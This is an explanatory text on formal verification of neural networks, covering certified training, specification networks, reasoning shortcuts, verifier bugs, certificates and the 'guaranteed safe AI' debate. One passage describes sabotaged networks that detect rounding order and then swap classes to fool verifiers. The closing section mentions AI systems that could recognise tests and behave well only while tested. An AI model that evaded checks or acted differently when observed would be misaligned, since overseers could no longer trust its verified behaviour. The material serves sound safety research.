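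If the allowance runs out, the verifier can still reuse the splits. At w = 1.3, the bounds for the first three quarters still pass, but the last one fails at 0.45. Splitting that quarter once more completes the proof, bringing the total to six bound computations. Starting again from the whole range would take nine. Keeping old splits can also waste computation. If w later drops to 0.4, one computation over the whole range would be enough, but a verifier that keeps the four quarters still does four.

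In the quadrotor experiments by Shi and colleagues, reusing the boxes from training made the final verification about three times as fast on the easier task and prevented a timeout on the harder one.

Scepter generates a program that works with any weights as long as the network design stays the same, so a training loop would need to generate it only once. The program must still recompute every bound after each weight update. The reported timings don't include computing the gradients that training would need.

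Another option is to train for many steps between checks, as counterexample-guided loops do. A loop that avoids network verification altogether can still be slow. On 8 of 10 tasks, Revel spent most of its training time updating its shield.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Training can also reduce the verifier's work by giving more ReLUs a fixed sign. Relusplitter, a tool behind one of the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs, whose sign is not fixed. Its developers use it to make easy checks harder, which suggests that unstable ReLUs add substantially to the verifier's work.

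If a ReLU's input lies between l and u, the product l·u is negative exactly when the ReLU is unstable. A training program can therefore add the penalty max(0, −l·u) for each ReLU. In the two-pixel example, the unstable ReLU has l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, so its penalty is 0.03.

Gradient descent on this penalty alone would raise the constant in that neuron from −0.7 to −0.6, so that the neuron's input is never negative. Verification would then be trivial, but the classifier would no longer be robust, because "cat" and "dog" tie when the second pixel reaches 0.3. Lowering the constant to −1 also prevents the input from changing sign, and "cat" then always wins by at least 0.2. Training therefore has to combine the reward for fixed signs with a loss for the actual requirement.

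Certified training trains a network both to meet the requirement and to give the verifier tighter bounds. Kaulen and colleagues measured how long complete verification took for the same network design trained in four ways. The figures are average seconds per CIFAR-10 image, with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Training method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 | 9.1 |
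| MTL-IBP | 47.4 | 11.7 |
| SABR | 52.0 | 15.5 |

At the smaller radius, networks trained with plain interval bounds (IBP) were about seven times as fast to verify as those trained with SABR, but their certified accuracy was lower, by more than 8 points for the networks compared earlier. At the larger radius, the verification times were much closer, and IBP was no longer the fastest.

Wider networks can be harder to verify. In the networks behind the competition's certified-training benchmark, doubling the width at ε = 2/255 raised the share of undecided images from 6.6% to 14.3%. Certified accuracy fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, although clean accuracy rose. The networks may well be robust on some of the undecided images. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that take little computation to verify, rather than keep extending time limits.

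### Why control over time costs more

Unlike a classifier, a controller affects its own next input, because its action changes the state of the system. To verify a whole trajectory, a verifier encloses the possible states after one step, uses that enclosure as the input to the next step, and so on. Any looseness in an enclosure carries over to later steps and can grow.

Suppose a controller sets u = −0.5x and the next state is x + u, so the true state halves at every step. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval bounds put u between −0.5 and 0.5 and the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The range grows because the bounds treat x and u as independent, even though u always has the opposite sign to x. After ten steps the true state is within 0.001 of zero, but the interval runs from about −58 to 58.

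A method that tracks how u depends on x would be exact here, but a neural controller also has unstable ReLUs. If 10 are unstable at each step, an exact check of five steps may involve 50 unstable ReLUs and up to 2⁵⁰ cases. The spacecraft controllers described earlier needed about 50 steps to dock. Splitting the set of states tightens the enclosures, but halving the range of each of six state variables gives 64 parts. Marzari and colleagues add that a requirement written in temporal logic can enlarge the problem exponentially, because the verifier must also track how much of the requirement each trajectory has met.

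Lyapunov and barrier functions avoid this long chain, but their conditions must hold over a large region of states, not just near one image. The verifier also has to analyse the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate together. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all 12 checks in a benchmark of safety certificates that covered the entire permitted state space. The systems in this benchmark had two to six state variables.

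## What has been proved when a trained system passes verification?

A verifier proves a statement about mathematical objects, namely a function, a set of inputs and a formula. The quadrotor checks in the 2026 verification competition, for instance, concern a set of equations. The proof applies to a real drone only if the air behaves as those equations assume and the onboard computer calculates the function the verifier analysed. If either condition fails, the drone can crash even though the proof is correct.

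### A stop sign has no formula

Most of the requirements so far were inequalities that an engineer could write down. A more useful requirement for a car is that it slows down whenever a stop sign comes into view. To express this in terms of pixels, the engineer would have to describe every position, angle, colour and state of wear that a stop sign can have. Xie, Kersting and Neider point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that anyone who could do that would not need machine learning to detect stop signs.

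They propose using a second neural network in place of the missing formula. Let f be the network that chooses a driving command from a camera image x, and let g be a network trained only to recognise stop signs. The requirement becomes

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. The rule now refers only to the outputs of two networks, so existing verifiers can handle it, but they have to analyse both networks at once. Xie and colleagues built their tool on Marabou and tried it on German traffic signs and handwritten digits.

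If f is proved to obey this rule, it can fail to brake at a real stop sign only when g misses the sign. The failure rate of f at stop signs is therefore at most the miss rate of g, which still has to be measured by testing. If g misses 2% of stop signs, a car that obeys the rule could still fail to brake at all of those.

The two networks may also make the same mistakes. If neither network's training data included snow-covered signs, both may miss one, and the verifier then finds no violation because g(x) is "no". Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data and preferably giving it a different design. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks.

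Another specification network can narrow the range of inputs. Verifiers that search all possible images often return counterexamples that no camera would record, and a network trained to recognise realistic images could exclude them. If this network mistakenly rejects a real photograph, the proof does not cover that photograph.

### Correct sums from misread digits

In many neurosymbolic systems, the rules apply to concepts that a network extracts from raw data. A standard test is visual addition, in which a network reads two handwritten digits and ordinary code adds them. The training labels give only the sum. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) describes a system that reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s. Its answer, 8, is correct, so the loss does not penalize the misreading. If an engineer later replaces addition with subtraction,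 the same reading gives 0 instead of −2.

Such misreadings can be systematic. Suppose the training set contains only two kinds of pairs, a 0 with a 3 and a 1 with a 2. Both have the sum 3. Let a(d) be the digit, from 0 to 3, that the network reads when it sees d. Perfect training accuracy requires only that

a(0) + a(3) = 3 and a(1) + a(2) = 3.

Each equation has four solutions, so 16 readings fit the data, but only one is right. One wrong reading reverses the scale, taking 0 as 3, 1 as 2, 2 as 1 and 3 as 0. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a system satisfies its rules with the wrong concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem and traces them to symmetries in the rules, such as the reversal in this example.

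Suppose someone proves that the output is never smaller than either digit, which is true of the addition code. Given a handwritten 3 and 2, the reversed system reads them as 0 and 1 and outputs 1, which is smaller than both. The proof holds for the digits as the network reads them, and it applies to the digits on the page only if the network reads them correctly.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network outputs "red light" in both cases, the car still stops whenever it should. Then a new rule allows the car to proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. In an emergency with a person on the road, the network outputs "red light" and no pedestrian, so the car drives on and could kill them. A proof that the car always stops when the network outputs "pedestrian" would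 not prevent this.

Bembenek and Murray call a system symbol correct on an input if it reads the right symbols from that input. They show that correct outputs cannot, in general, guarantee symbol correctness. Their example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. More data or a better training algorithm would not help, because the right and wrong readings give the same output on every input. The result assumes that training receives no information about the true symbols.

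The remedies therefore add information. In the digit example, the extra pair 0 + 0 = 0 forces the network to read 0 and 3 correctly, and 1 + 1 = 2 does the same for the other two digits. For XOR, training the same network on a second task, AND, exposes the reversal, because reading two 0s as two 1s gives the wrong answer. Labelling some of the concepts directly also works, but people have to supply the labels.

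Whether shortcuts remain also depends on the network's design. If the network reads each image separately and the training set includes every digit paired with itself, perfect accuracy on addition rules out shortcuts, since 2a(d) = 2d, where a(d) is the network's reading of digit d. A network that sees both images at once can still read a 3 and a 5 as two 4s. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototypes, or representative examples, as another way to tie concepts to their intended meaning. Marconato and colleagues review about ten remedies and conclude that finding effective ones that need little labelling remains an open problem.

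### When the wind exceeds the model

The proof about the car in a cross-wind allowed 1.25 for the controller, 0.75 for sensor errors and 1 for changes in the wind, which add up to the 3 units between the car and the edge of the road. If the wind changes by 1.5 in a single step, the total becomes 3.5, and the car may leave the road even though its controller still obeys the verified rule. Revel's shields depend on their worst-case model in the same way.

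Engineers can assume a stronger wind, but that leaves the controller less freedom. If they assumed changes of 1.5, the controller's allowance would fall from 1.25 to 0.75. At 2.25 nothing would be left, and no controller could pass. Chiatti and colleagues observe that guarantees for neural networks often rely on simplified assumptions, and this trade-off is one reason.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a proof about a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its environment. They propose writing these assumptions, such as sensor quality and response time, into each component's interface. A component should report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, and a monitor then switches from the learned controller to a simpler,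 verified one (a Simplex architecture).

This is a good reply if the problem develops slowly, such as a sensor gradually getting dirty. A sudden gust is harder to handle because the monitor detects it only after it has pushed the car, and by then it may be impossible for any controller to keep the car on the road. The proof for the fallback controller also makes assumptions about the wind.

### Rounding and the order of addition

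Verifiers usually analyse a network as a function on real numbers, but the computer that runs it uses floating-point numbers and rounds the result of each operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ignoring this rounding can make proofs wrong in practice. They developed an efficient search for inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims, and constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

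Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this isn't enough. They give the example of computing

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

from left to right in double precision, with rounding downwards. The result is 0, because the format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1. An interval verifier that uses the second order gets the interval from 1 to 1, with nothing to round. A deployed program that uses the first order outputs 0, which lies outside the proven bounds. When many processors share a calculation, the order can even vary from run to run.

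An attacker can use such a sum to make a network behave differently in a chosen environment. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the environment from the order or precision of its arithmetic and then, for instance, swap the classes. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In a network trained without sabotage, rounding errors are normally small, so a proof with a comfortable margin will probably still hold. To guarantee this, the verifier has to account for the arithmetic of the deployed program. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as one way to do this. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for floating-point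 programs.

### Faults in the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs, and they contain bugs. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every check in a benchmark of vision transformers. No tool found a counterexample, but the proofs were later found to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary benchmarks cannot reveal such errors, since nobody knows the right answers to the hardest checks. The 200 proofs that ACT reported for vision transformers in 2026 are uncertain for the same reason.

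SoundnessBench solves this by planting counterexamples. For each chosen image, Zhou and colleagues pick a wrong label and a random point within the perturbation radius. They train the network to score that label highest at that point, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the point easier for attacks to find. Adversarial training makes the network robust elsewhere. They then discard every planted point that a stronger attack finds.

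SoundnessBench has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that claims to prove any of these cases robust must be wrong, and the benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set of SoundnessBench checks, all of which have counterexamples.

A bug in the verifier could do extra harm inside a training loop, because training searches for weights that the verifier accepts. If the verifier wrongly accepts some weights, the search may settle on them. Using a different verifier for the final check would reduce this risk.

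### Proofs that a simple program can check

A verifier can pass every planted test and still have bugs. A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier write out a certificate, a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the one-weight network at w = 1.2, for example, y = 1 − 0.2x and x is at most 1. A counterexample would need y below 0.5. The certificate can be the single number 0.2. The checker multiplies x ≤ 1 by 0.2, combines the result with the formula for y and gets y ≥ 0.8, which rules out a counterexample. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the number.

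If the verifier had to split ReLUs into cases, the certificate must contain such numbers for every case and can become very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a way to shrink certificates and notes that there have been only a handful of attempts to produce certificates at all.

When a verifier produces a certificate, the checker must be trusted instead of the verifier. Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, so it could share some of the verifier's weaknesses. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that proving a whole mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible, and reports that researchers have instead produced a certified checker. According to *PICID* (2025), this is the only formally verified checker for such proofs, but it does not support basic optimisations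 that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. PICID writes its proofs in a standard format that existing checkers can read.

Another approach is to prove the verifier's method sound once, for all networks. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) does this by running the method on symbols that stand for an arbitrary network. The proof covers the mathematics of the method but not the large software libraries that implement it.

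### From test images to new images

Suppose a network has a certified accuracy of 64% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Each of the 6,400 proofs covers a small box around one image. A new photograph almost certainly lies outside all of these boxes, so none of the proofs applies to it.

The test result does support a statistical estimate of certified accuracy on new images. If the test images are a random sample from the same source as the new ones, and nobody used them to choose the network, then that accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of 64%, with 95% confidence. Both conditions can fail, and published results for certified training commonly violate the second. An engineer could also run the verifier on each new photograph, but a proof would show only that the network gives nearby images the same label, and that label could still be wrong.

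### Bounding every network that training could produce

The training data may also be unreliable, because of an attack like the one on the malware detector or because some labels are wrong. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the values each weight could reach in training if up to n examples were altered, removed or replaced.

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) tracks an interval for each weight. At every step, it bounds the network's outputs, then the gradient for each example, and then the average gradient over the batch, allowing for n altered examples. The update is

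new lower limit = old lower limit − η × upper limit of the gradient,

new upper limit = old upper limit − η × lower limit of the gradient.

Consider a model with one weight, w, that predicts wx and is trained with squared error. The batch has four examples, all with x = 1 and the label 2, and an attacker may change one label by up to 0.5. The gradient for each example is 2(w − label). At the start, w is 1, so each unaltered example has a gradient of −2, while the altered one can have any gradient from −3 to −1. The average gradient therefore lies between −2.25 and −1.75. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the new weight lies between 1.175 and 1.225, compared with 1.2 without the attack.

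In the second step, w is already uncertain, so the average gradient lies between −1.9 and −1.3. AGT puts the new weight between 1.305 and 1.415, whereas the weights that training can really reach run from 1.315 to 1.405. Interval arithmetic again ignores a dependence, here that of the gradient on the weight, and the looseness builds up over time:

| Steps | Width of the true range | Width of the interval |
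|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 9.33 |

The attacker's real influence levels off at 0.25, while the interval keeps growing. Sosnin and colleagues likewise found that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data. In a test with 128 examples and 10 weights, where the attacker could flip one label, the final intervals had a total width of 339.7. An exact method reduced this to 15.3 but took 54 minutes instead of about 2 seconds.

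If examples can be replaced, training must clip every gradient to a fixed range, because a completely new example could have a gradient of any size. If κ is the clipping limit, n new examples can change the sum of the gradients by at most nκ.

After training, a verifier can check whether a prediction stays the same for every combination of weights within the intervals. Sosnin and colleagues took a network that distinguishes normal from abnormal retinal scans, trained its final layers further on images of a disease missing from its earlier training data, and applied the method to those layers. Up to 20% of the new images in each batch could be mislabelled before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy without them. The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot change the starting weights, the order of the data or settings such as the learning rate.

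Other methods can give stronger guarantees but take longer to run. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, an approach that trains 3,000 separate models did better than AGT in every test, but it took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for AGT.

### From stable training to new data

AGT can also help predict how well a network will do on new data. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) studies the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. If a network is stable, meaning that replacing any one training example barely changes the loss, it cannot depend much on having seen particular examples, so the expected gap must be small. Earlier methods for bounding stability required restrictive assumptions about the loss or used estimates that could be too low.

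AGT gives a guaranteed bound on stability for one particular dataset S, but the expected gap depends on all the datasets that could have been drawn. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore also consider datasets that differ from S. Let ε(S′) measure how much the loss can change when one example in the dataset S′ is replaced, and let d be the number of examples in which S′ differs from S. They define B as the largest value of

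ε(S′) × e^(−βd)

over all datasets S′ of the same size, so that more distant datasets count for less. For n training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected gap ≤ B × exp(β√(n·log(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8).

With β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any n. For example, if AGT shows that B is at most 0.02, the expected gap is at most about 0.08.

This guarantee covers unseen data, which proofs around test points do not. But it concerns the gap averaged over possible training sets, so the gap for any one trained network could be larger. It also applies to the ordinary loss, not robustness, and assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data.

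Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested their method on small classifiers, most with a single hidden layer of 16 nodes. Some took their inputs from a large image or language model with fixed weights. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds, but became looser as the classifiers got deeper. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that a smaller bound may reflect a more precise analysis rather than a network that generalises better.

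### Can proofs make advanced AI safe?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed using proofs to support the safety of very capable AI systems. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

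The case for formal verification rests on the limits of testing. A capable system might behave well in every test and still cause a disaster later, either because the tests missed a rare situation or because the system could recognise the tests. A proof also covers situations that nobody tried. People can check a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, so an untrusted system could do the difficult work of finding it.

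The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. One of its aims was a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI's proposed actions within a defined area of use. Writing proofs has since become much easier, as the results of AI provers in Lean show. The 2026 agenda by Zheng and colleagues divides the work in a similar way but is more modest. Large AI models help draft specifications and world models, and separate tools check the drafts wherever correctness has a formal definition. Zheng and colleagues do not try to verify the large models themselves, because the problems with scale and specification are severe.

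Critics doubt that anyone can supply the first two parts of the framework. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not directly to the world. He says the most serious threats from AI involve biology and human society, which are too complex to model precisely enough for a strong proof. Even a good model would need measurements of the current state of the world that nobody can take. Better provers would not solve this, since a valid proof from a false model can still lead to a false conclusion about the world.

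Supporters can reply that a world model can be a worst-case model like Revel's, which doesn't have to predict everything, and that the proof can concern a narrow property, such as a medical pump never exceeding a certain dose. This reply works for the controllers and programs described earlier, where engineers can write down the requirement and most of the relevant physics. It is much less convincing for a general ban on causing harm, because even "stop sign" has no formula, and using a network as the specification means having to trust that network.

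The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of the work people want from advanced AI is in areas with reliable models. A gatekeeper for a power grid could use well-understood equations for voltage and load. For an AI that advises people, the world model would also have to predict what they do with the advice.
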